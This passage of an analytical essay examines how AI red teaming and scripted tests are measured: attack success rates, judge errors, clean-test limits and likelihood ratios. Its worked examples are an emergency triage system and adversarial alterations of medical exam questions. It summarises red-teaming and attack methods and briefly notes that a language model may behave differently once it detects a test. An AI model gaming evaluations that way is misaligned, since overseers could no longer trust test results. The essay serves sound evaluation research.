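| Cost | High for each tester, and companies seldom publish it | Low for each tester, but somebody must review many reports | Low for each attempt, though people must still check the verdicts |
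| Range | Deep in the fields the organisers chose | Varied experience, but a pull towards easy failures | Very many variations on the failures its instructions name |
| Repeatability | Low, since it depends on a few individuals | Low for each person, though a large group may show patterns | Anyone can run the program again, but its path may differ |

In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, most of them run by companies, members of the public usually had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. They tended to focus on risks where harmful outputs were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Expert teams explored other risks in more detail, and two of the case studies mention red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the experts also had more time and sometimes better access. None of the six exercises gave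 a large public group open-ended instructions and plenty of time, which would help separate the effect of expertise from those of time and access.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and automated red teaming as cheaper and more consistent. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had a higher success rate than people on most of the challenges. They did best on tasks that required systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that required a new idea. However, someone had already set the goal of each challenge, and CSET points out that an automation tool can't decide which failures are worth looking for.

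Automated testers are also less consistent than their reputation suggests. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85% of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, which makes it better than Flash-Lite for finding many routes but worse for confirming a single weakness. Based on the paper's comparison with a similar tool, a run costs well under a dollar, so an organisation can afford 100 runs and report the uncertainty. With 56 successes in 100, the true rate probably lies between about 46% and 66%. Few triage errors, however, are as easy to recognise as a successful break-in.

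### How instructions change the findings

Instructions to red teams vary widely in length and detail. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some instructions were a single sentence, while others were more than 500 words long. Some did not define what would count as harm.

The researchers then used a simulation to test the effect of the instructions' wording. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking program used all 45 against five language models, making 22,500 attempts, and another model judged the responses. The attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower kind and 17.3% when they named one specific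 harm. Other features of the instructions made a larger difference. The success rate was 21.7% with worked examples and 14.4% without them. It was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not vary these features independently. Each of the five original texts either had them or lacked them, so something else about the texts may explain the gap. The comparison between kinds of harm is firmer. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model under test shifted them by 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model. However, the testers were simulated, and human testers might ignore their instructions or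 interpret them more freely than a program does.

If the call centre tells its paramedics to concentrate on chest pain, they are unlikely to discover that the software mishandles a child calling for a parent. If they then report few failures, that would be partly because of what they were told to test.

### What an attack success rate measures

Organisers often sum up an exercise as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the judge decides that the system failed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons between such rates are unsound. For a comparison to be sound, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and they must measure those quantities validly. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would break the first condition, however many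 patients took part.

Suppose two teams test rival call-priority products on the same 50 emergencies. The first team rewords each emergency once and submits it to product X. The second submits ten rewordings of each emergency to product Y and counts the emergency as a failure if any of them gets a priority 3 or 4. Assume that each rewording has a 10% chance of making X fail and a 5% chance of making Y fail, independently of the others. The first team should report a failure rate of about 10%. The chance that Y passes all ten versions is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the second team should report a failure rate of about 40%. Product Y appears to fail four times as often as X, although it fails half as often on each attempt.

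If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The average rate alone isn't enough to convert one team's figure into the other's with this formula. X's 10% could mean that every emergency has a 10% chance of failing, in which case its best-of-ten rate would be 65%. It could also mean that five of the 50 emergencies always fail and the other 45 never do, and then the best-of-ten rate would still be 10%. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each emergency.

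The threat model determines whether to count one attempt or ten. Counting ten makes sense for a fraudster who can resubmit a benefit claim until it passes, but a woman with chest pain usually describes it once, so one attempt is the right count. Neither rate is the error rate in ordinary use, because both teams chose their wordings to cause failures.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in published research. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method, but its own method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested an older model by repeating unaltered requests 50 times each, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 specialised methods in another study had scored 88% on that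 model, though with a different judge. Much of the apparent power of such methods may come from the number of attempts.

The second condition, valid measurement, fails if the test requests don't match the harm they are supposed to represent. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the company's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

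The judge's errors also distort the measured failure rate. If a system fails in a share *a* of attempts, and the judge catches a share *s* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the acceptable outputs, the expected measured rate is *sa* + *f*(1 − *a*). Suppose two systems both fail half the time. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable outputs, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable outputs, the measured rate is 60%. The first system appears clearly safer, even though the judge classifies 80% of outputs correctly in both cases. As with a scripted suite's oracle, small errors matter most when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, the measured rate is nearly 6%.

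Automated judges can be much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 outputs an automated judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (its text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement). On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other automated judges did little better than chance on average. *ARES* (2026) reports a far better result. Three security researchers checked 100 randomly chosen outputs and agreed with 96% of the automated judge's "unsafe" verdicts and all of its "safe" ones.

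Differences between the two samples could explain much of the gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out everything that the original judge had passed, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Some of its attacks also made thousands of attempts and kept the output that a judge rated most harmful, which selects the judge's mistakes along with the real failures. A judge's accuracy on one kind of output is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) wanted every automated judge tested on the specific task before anyone relied on it. Switching to human judges doesn't easily solve the problem, because the field has no standards for choosing them, according to the same paper. The call centre could have physicians recheck a random sample of the outputs, including some that the judge had passed,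 and use the results to correct the rate.

### "Security theater" and the reply

Feffer and colleagues' 2024 charge of "security theater" rests partly on what happened after the six exercises they examined. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only three produced published examples of the failures, and the published accounts often described repairs in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they were adequate. Internal testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and external testers usually can't block one. There is no agreed definition of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also finds, so a company can declare almost any exercise successful.

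Critics can also object that the results aren't repeatable, and that a scientific measurement is weak evidence if it depends on who takes it. Another team, or the same team with other instructions and another week, would probably have found different failures.

Defenders of red teaming can reply that its purpose is to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof", which look for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought of. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that in all six of their cases, the red team revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The search doesn't have to be repeatable, as long as the failure it finds can be reproduced. Even if nobody could retrace how the paramedics came up with last night's curry, anyone can enter their description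 again and check whether the software still returns a 4.

The reply is sound, but it also limits what a supplier may claim. One reproducible failure is good evidence that the system can fail in that way, provided a competent judge has assessed it against a criterion set beforehand. A fall in the attack success rate from 12% to 4% is evidence of improvement only if the testers, instructions, time, access, counting rule and judge stayed much the same. If the paramedics find nothing in three days, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find a dangerous failure had there been one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) bases a formal analysis on this point.

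## How much can a clean test or a single failure prove?

Software can pass every case in a test by luck. Suppose the call centre's software under-triages a share *p* of emergencies. It gets one randomly chosen emergency right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 emergencies right in a row. A clean result on 100 emergencies is therefore weak evidence that the software under-triages fewer than 1% of them in general.

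### What a clean test rules out

A clean result is evidence against failure rates that would make such a result unlikely. Testers usually take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance, which gives the equation (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of cases. Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is how many clean cases testers need to rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence.

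| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The top row fits the call centre's requirement that at least 95% of callers in immediate danger get priority 1. Only emergencies count towards the total. If 2% of calls are emergencies, the centre would have to review about 15,000 random calls to find 299 emergencies.

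When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. If the first 100 patients have no cardiac arrests, the risk could still be as high as 3%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the familiar margin-of-error formula doesn't help here, because with no failures it gives a rate of zero, plus or minus zero.

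Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 cases if none fail, or 473 if one does. Testers have to choose between these rules before they start. A team that plans for 299 clean cases, sees one failure and carries on to 473 gives the software a second chance to pass. Software that fails exactly 1% of the time would then pass about 7.6% of the time, not the 5% the team believes.

The 95% means that software with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass 299 cases less than 5% of the time. The probability that this software's rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers knew before the test, so it need not be 95%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that testers should state that knowledge and use it, because it matters most when there are no failures to count. After 12 clean cases, one common starting assumption that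 is meant to be neutral gives an expected failure rate of 7%, and another gives 4%.

The same paper warns that using cautious upper limits in later decisions can backfire. Suppose the centre's old software is known to miss 10% of emergencies, and a replacement has handled 20 without a miss. The replacement's upper limit is 14%. A manager who treats 14% as the replacement's failure rate will keep the old software, although the replacement is probably better.

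### The oncology telephone-triage study

*The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues, 2026) tested three publicly available systems, OpenEvidence, ChatGPT and Google Gemini, on invented calls from women having cancer treatment. A gynaecology resident wrote 20 short cases using a British triage guide for cancer nurses. Three consultants agreed on the urgency of each case: 12 were red (urgent assessment), five were amber (review within 24 hours) and three were green (advice at home). The researchers gave each case to each system once and asked whether the patient could stay at home.

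Each system recommended urgent assessment in all 12 red cases. The upper limit on its miss rate for such cases is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/12</sup>, or about 22%. A system that missed one urgent case in five would still have a 7% chance of getting all 12 right. Pooling the three systems' results to make 36 clean cases would give a limit of 8%, but that figure would not describe any one system, and all three answered the same 12 cases.

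The limit also depends on how the consultants classified the answers. OpenEvidence advised a same-day or next-day assessment for a patient who had lost 15 kg, and the consultants counted this as urgent. If they had counted it as a miss, OpenEvidence's upper limit would have been 34%.

On the eight less urgent cases, OpenEvidence agreed with the consultants twice, ChatGPT four times and Gemini three times. Most of the errors were over-triage. The overall accuracy of 70% to 80% therefore depends heavily on the large share of urgent cases, and it would be lower on a telephone line that gets mostly minor complaints. Psilopatis and colleagues warn against treating the clean result as evidence that the systems reliably recognize emergencies in practice. Their red cases had textbook symptoms, such as a high fever during chemotherapy or no urine since the day before, but real callers often leave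 out the detail that makes a case obvious.

### Independent and representative cases

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and that they are drawn from the calls the software will handle in use. Few test suites meet either condition.

Cases are not independent if testers write them in families. Suppose the call centre takes 30 emergencies and rewords each one ten times. If the software handles one version of a heart attack correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too, so the second result adds less information than the first. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 cases carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit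 rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all ten versions always pass or fail together, the 300 cases carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the limit is about 10%. Kaur describes this correction as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Sampling several responses per prompt can also make a failure rate ambiguous. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Users see individual responses, though, and the published figures don't give the number of harmful ones. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

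Even a large set of independent cases provides little evidence of how the software performs in use if it leaves out some kinds of call. Suppose children make 2% of the emergency calls, the software mishandles all of them, and the centre tests it on 299 calls from adults. The test can come out clean while the failure rate in use is at least 2%. Kaur gives the general result that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the real ones.

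Kaur also measured the gap for two published collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing their wording with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. Requests within the collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. But those questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the collections resemble real attacks.

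The clean-test limit also assumes that the test oracle detects every failure. If the physicians who check the results miss one failure in four, 299 apparently clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%, rather than above 1%. The limit doesn't apply to the three days of red teaming, because the paramedics chose their descriptions to cause failures and based each one on the last.

### When a clean sheet outweighs one failure

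The centre can use a likelihood ratio to judge whether a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure, which an upper limit doesn't show. The ratio is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A result with a ratio of 1 is uninformative because it leaves the odds unchanged.

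Kaur's July 2026 preprint applies the idea to AI evaluations. Kaur, the sole author, works at the research arm of the security company APIsec and says the mathematics is elementary and dates back to 1983. The preprint's contribution is to work out what the mathematics implies for testers.

Kaur uses a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, to compare the hypothesis that a system fails at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. The table converts some of the results into probabilities for a tester who initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

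| Failure rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | Probability of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 or 1 in 400 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

A system that fails at a rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times in 520 attempts, and a system with half that rate should fail two or three times. No failures would be surprising in either case, but much more so at the higher rate, which is why a clean test lowers the probability that the system has the higher rate from 50% to 7%. A single failure is also fewer than expected at either rate, so it too is evidence for the lower one. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and half that, both systems would probably pass all 520 prompts. A clean test then barely changes the probability, while a single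 failure is nearly twice as likely to have come from the worse system.

A clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence when it is below. This threshold falls as the test gets larger, reaching about 7 in a million with 100,000 prompts, so a clean result on a larger test is informative about rarer failures.

These figures depend on comparing each rate with half that rate, where one failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate. If a tester instead wants to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, a single failure in 520 attempts would multiply those odds by about 60, while no failures would reduce them by only about 40%.

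A reproducible failure also settles whether the software can fail in that way, which no clean test can do. Kaur treats this question separately from the question of failure rates, and calls it invalid to divide the evidence on one by the evidence on the other, which makes a single failure look 18 times as strong as a clean test.

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds. The regulator would need a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less before approving the system. That takes 915 clean cases for the comparison in the table's top row, 9,204 for the one at 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for the one at 1 in 10,000.

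Kaur then looked at eight published test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 cases. Seven were big enough for a clean result to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none was big enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. Showing that one system is better than another takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each system. A supplier with 520 clean cases may have good evidence that its software fails less than 1% of the time, but hardly any that the latest version fails half as often as the last. Kaur compared only the size of the suites, not their quality, because they measure different things, including whether a model refuses harmless requests.

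### What a red team's result is worth

The same ratio applies to a red-team exercise. Kaur asks how likely the team is to break an unsafe system and how likely it is to break a safe one. Here "safe" means acceptable, since a determined team can make almost any software do something wrong.

Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A successful attack multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a failed campaign multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. If the tester initially thought the system was 50% likely to be unsafe, one failed campaign lowers that probability to 10%. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to favor a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by the same factor of 9.

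Now suppose another team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Its attack success rate against unsafe systems is just as high, but a success multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by only 1.06. Five failed campaigns would lower those odds by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failure by the first team does. If a team breaks 90% of both, neither its successes nor its failures are evidence, because each result is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe. Vendors who advertise a high attack success rate, even a validly measured one, give buyers only one of the two numbers they need.

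Kaur made up these percentages to show how the calculation works, and few organisations know the real ones for their own red teams. To measure the chance of breaking an unsafe system, the call centre could give the paramedics a version of the software with a known fault, without telling them which version they have. For example, it could remove the rule for chest pain in people who play down their symptoms and see whether the paramedics find the gap within three days. The chance of breaking an acceptable system is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that the system is acceptable. The result will also be too optimistic if a language model behaves differently once it detects a test.

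Evaluators can also overcount their tests. A paramedic who tries 100 descriptions has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests, because each description is based on the response to the last. To get a second result, the centre has to start again with different people who haven't seen the first team's notes. Kaur considers this kind of overcounting the most likely way for an evaluator to exaggerate what a clean red-team exercise proves.

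### Looking for failures and sampling ordinary use

Developers test a system to repair its faults as well as to prove its reliability, and a method that is good at proving reliability may not be the best way to achieve it. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared two approaches by how often the software would still fail after developers had repaired every fault that testing exposed.

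In debug testing, testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random from the operational profile and see whether failures occur. This distinction is separate from the one between scripted suites and red teaming. A scripted list of babies on either side of the three-month rule is debug testing, while a random sample of last year's calls is operational testing.

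Suppose fault *i* causes a failure in a share *q<sub>i</sub>* of ordinary uses, and each debug test has a chance *d<sub>i</sub>* of exposing it. After *T* independent tests, the fault is still there with probability (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The expected failure rate of the repaired software is the sum of *q<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*T*</sup> over the faults. The same formula applies to operational testing, where the chance of exposing a fault is the rate at which it causes failures, *q<sub>i</sub>*. Random sampling therefore tends to find the most frequent faults first.

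Suppose the call-priority software has two faults. Fault A misreads a common abbreviation and affects 1 call in 1,000. Fault B appears only with an unusual combination of symptoms and affects 1 call in 100,000. A team that looks for failures has a 10% chance of finding A during the whole exercise, because it is unlikely to think of checking the abbreviation, and a 90% chance of finding B. Another team, which tests 2,000 random calls, has about an 86.5% chance of finding A (1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>) and about a 2% chance of finding B (1 − 0.99999<sup>2,000</sup>).

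| | Failures per million calls before testing | Expected after looking for failures | Expected after random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 1,000 | 900 | 135 |
| Fault B | 10 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Both | 1,010 | 901 | 145 |

Random sampling leaves an expected failure rate of 0.000145, compared with 0.0009 for the team that looked for failures. That team will probably have a finding to report, since it usually finds B, but it has hardly changed how often the software fails.

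The order reverses if B is much more dangerous than A. Suppose A delays a call-back by ten minutes, B leaves somebody to die at home, and the centre judges one failure of B to be as bad as 1,000 failures of A. The harm left after looking for failures is then 900 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,900 units per million calls. After random sampling it is 135 + 9.8 × 1,000, or about 9,900. The two methods leave equal harm when a failure of B is about 87 times as bad as a failure of A.

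Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, not by how serious those failures are. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest applying the analysis separately to each level of severity. The call centre could do that by separating faults that might kill a caller from faults that might waste an ambulance. It would still need to know how likely its testers are to find each kind, and the 10% and 90% above are invented.

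### How good the testers' guesses have to be

Testers who look for failures can do very well, but only if they look in the right places. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one large fault that causes failures in 1% of uses and five small ones that cause failures in 0.1% each. The testers have six tests to bring the total failure rate down from 1.5% to 1%, so they must find either the large fault or all five small ones.

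If their debug tests are certain to expose every small fault, they are certain to reach the target. If each small fault instead has a 50% chance of turning up, which is still a very good detection rate, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for six random tests. But they have only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for random testing, because random testing gets six tries at the large fault and they get one. Such a team would file many reports but have little effect on the software's reliability. Frankl and colleagues describe the example as somewhat contrived, and it uses far higher failure rates than critical software should have.

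Two testing methods can also produce similar average failure rates but leave different faults behind. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extended the analysis to a population of programs, each with its own random set of faults. In their main example, a program could have up to ten large faults, each unlikely to be present, and up to 20 small ones, most of which were usually present. After 16,384 tests, debug testing and operational testing had both cut the average failure rate to about a tenth of its original value. But about 10% of the programs that had gone through debug testing still had a large fault, compared with almost none of those that had gone through operational testing.

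After twice as many tests, debug testing had the better average by a factor of nearly seven, but about 1.2% of the programs tested this way were still worse than the average program before any testing. A call centre buys one program, so it may care more about avoiding a terrible one than about the average. Pizza and Strigini worked from a few examples and offer their conclusions as conjectures. In this example, debug testing was equally good at finding large and small faults, which they don't claim is typical.

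Debug testing also can't show how reliable the repaired software is, however many faults it has removed. The centre needs a fresh random sample for that, because the cases that exposed the old faults no longer represent ordinary use. If 2,000 new random calls produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.15%, or 1,500 failures per million calls. That is ten times the rate that random sampling left in the two-fault example, and too high to rule out even fault A. Ruling out a failure as rare as B would take about 300,000 calls without a failure. Frankl and colleagues conclude that when failures are very rare, a deliberate search offers the only hope of further improvement, but the developers won't be able to demonstrate that they have achieved it.

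Their model fits adaptive red teaming poorly. The formula assumes that tests are independent and equally likely to expose a given fault, and they acknowledge that testers who learn from earlier results break this assumption. After the paramedics got a 3 for "a bit of indigestion", their next description was much more likely to get a 4 than their first had been. The model may therefore underrate a good red team, and it may overrate one that follows a false lead for three days. It also assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes the whole fault without adding a new one, but a supplier that only added "indigestion" to its list of trigger phrases would leave part of the fault in place.

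Kaur thinks the most important open question for the analysis is how well adaptive searches find very rare failures. With fixed tests, a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many cases to rule out. A search that follows clues might need fewer cases, but nobody can calculate how many fewer from the failure rate alone. The number also depends on how quickly testers recognise a clue, which has to be measured in experiments with human testers.

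## Do the two methods find different failures in the same system?

Finding out whether scripted suites and red teams find different failures requires using both on the same system and comparing the failures one by one. Both groups of testers should have the same amount of time, and the same judges should rule on every output. NIST's pilot evaluation and a large study of medical language models used both methods but did not meet all of these conditions. The experiments that come closest to meeting them tested a text editor.

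### NIST's pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe how five organisations submitted seven applications to be tested with fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. NIST published example scores for three of them. The travel planner had to give factual information, and red teamers tried to make it invent landmarks or suggest impossible routes, such as driving from San Diego to Honolulu. The TV guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. The meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions. Scores run up to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the output isn't valid or reliable for its intended use.

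| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the travel planner and the TV guide look safer than the other two methods did, but they made the meal planner look much riskier. NIST warns that comparisons between applications are not meaningful because each had a different task, so the meal planner's score of 6.30 doesn't show that it was the worst of the three. Only scores within a row can be compared, and only roughly.

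One reason is that there were few fixed prompts, with five for the travel planner, three for the TV guide and eight for the meal planner, so one bad answer could change a score a lot. The meal planner's prompts were all about the same Fourth of July barbecue, and some of them invited mistakes. The script followed a request for food suitable for someone with coeliac disease, who can't eat gluten, with a question about whether the ingredients shouldn't include cheese. Red teamers could try anything, and many of their attacks probably failed. This may have lowered the red-team score, even though the most useful result of a red-team exercise is the worst failure it finds.

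The scores also combine different questions. The fixed-prompt score comes entirely from annotators who read the dialogues, while the other two scores give equal weight to the annotators' answers and the testers' questionnaires. Averaging only the five questions that annotators answered for all three methods leaves the order unchanged for the travel planner and the meal planner. But for the TV guide, red teaming then has the highest score, at 3.74, compared with 2.88 for field testing and 2.29 for fixed prompts.

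The TV guide's high field-testing score came from the questionnaires. Ordinary users gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which translated to a risk score of 5.00 for each. Their answers on whether it had revealed spoilers gave a risk score of 0. The annotators' question about broken guardrails scored 5.40 in the red-team dialogues and 3.26 in the field tests. So the red teamers got the guide to break its rules more often, or more clearly, while the ordinary users were mostly unhappy with how little it told them. This is the pilot's best evidence that the methods find different failures, but it comes from a single application.

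The annotators often found it hard to recognise a failure. On 111 of the 741 occasions (15%) when they had to decide whether an application had broken a guardrail, they could not tell.

### Medical language models

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests was much larger in a study of medical questions. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, which they revised in 2026, tested 16 language models on MedQA, a scripted suite in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86%. For each model, they then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and had an attacking program alter them. The program stopped when the model gave a wrong answer or after five rounds. Typically, 94% of the correct answers turned into wrong ones. (The text calls this figure a median, and a chart calls it a mean.)

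The program, itself built on a language model, could make only six kinds of change. Pan and colleagues rated how plausible each would be in practice.

| Alteration | What the program does | Correct answer afterwards | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "None of the options are correct" | The new option | Low |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which treatment is *not* the best | All the options except the original answer | Low |
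| Choice expansion | Adds similar wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | Unchanged | Low |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark, for example about a relative | Unchanged | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Adds sentences in favour of a wrong answer, such as that most colleagues prefer it | Unchanged | High |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes a number impossible, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and adds an option saying that the text contains false information | The new option | High |

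The program read the model's earlier answers before choosing the next alteration. It began with one or two alterations at a time and used larger combinations in the last two rounds. Each round started from the original question so that the text would not drift too far.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a multiple-choice question about why a man could catch gonorrhoea a second time, and kept answering correctly through four rounds of changes to the question. In the fifth round, the program added a remark about a cousin's puppy needing vaccinations and asked which options were *not* the best explanation. Four of the five options were now correct, but the model chose only three, leaving out "Lack of necessary vaccination", so its answer counted as a failure.

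### What the 94% means

The 94% is the share of questions for which the program found at least one altered version that the model got wrong, not an estimate of how often the model would be wrong in a clinic. Like any attack success rate, it depends on the number of attempts. If each round had the same independent chance of causing an error, 94% after five rounds would correspond to 1 − 0.06<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 43% per round. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most resistant model, failed on 69% of its questions, which corresponds to about 21% per round. These conversions are approximate because the program learned from earlier rounds and used stronger combinations in later ones. Most of the models failed within three rounds.

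The procedure also counts only changes for the worse, because it starts with questions that the model got right, some of them probably by luck.

Another part of the drop may come from a change in the instructions. Before altering the questions, Pan and colleagues stopped telling the models that only one option was correct and told them that more than one could be. That alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%, and it cut the scores of three models (Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3) by more than 35%. The new instruction stayed in place during the attacks, so it may explain many of those three models' failures.

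A fixed list of altered questions would probably have found many of the failures that the adaptive program found. Question inversion, the most effective alteration, had an average failure rate of 60%. Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3 often failed at the first attack, before the program had anything to adapt to. Adaptation mattered more for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which rarely failed at the first attack and usually failed only when the program changed its strategy and combined several alterations. To measure what adaptation adds, researchers could apply the same alterations in a fixed order, with the same limit of five rounds, and compare the two failure rates.

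Three of the six alterations change the correct answer. Question inversion turns a single choice into a request for a complete list, and a model that leaves out one item gets no credit. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the gonorrhoea question this way, although none of the options it chose was wrong. In another example, the program changed a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from 4.2 to 420 mg/dL, and the only correct answer became the option saying that the text contained false information. The prompt told the model to choose that option if it noticed a false value, so the test was fair, but it tested proofreading as well as diagnosis. A doctor who spotted the missing decimal point might still have made the right diagnosis.

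Pan and colleagues defend the implausible alterations as tests of understanding. In their view, a model that can identify the best treatment should also be able to identify treatments that are not the best, and one that fails has probably memorised the exam. That may be true of some models, but a model that lost track of a long list or misread "not" would also fail. A hospital would learn more from the failure rates for the plausible alterations, but the paper is unclear about one of these. Its results section calls cognitive bait "highly effective" on the exam questions, while its discussion calls cognitive-bias attacks on them "ineffective".

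Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians reviewed 100 examples of each of three kinds of alteration and judged 4% of the inverted questions, 3% of those with impossible values and 14% of those with extra options to be invalid. The program stopped as soon as the model's answer differed from the new answer key, so a wrong key could end an attack and count as a failure. If 5% of the altered questions had a wrong key, and the model's answer differed from it every time, five rounds would produce a false failure for up to 23% of questions (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). The program checked its questions for validity, and wrong keys could account for some of the 94% failure rate but not most of it.

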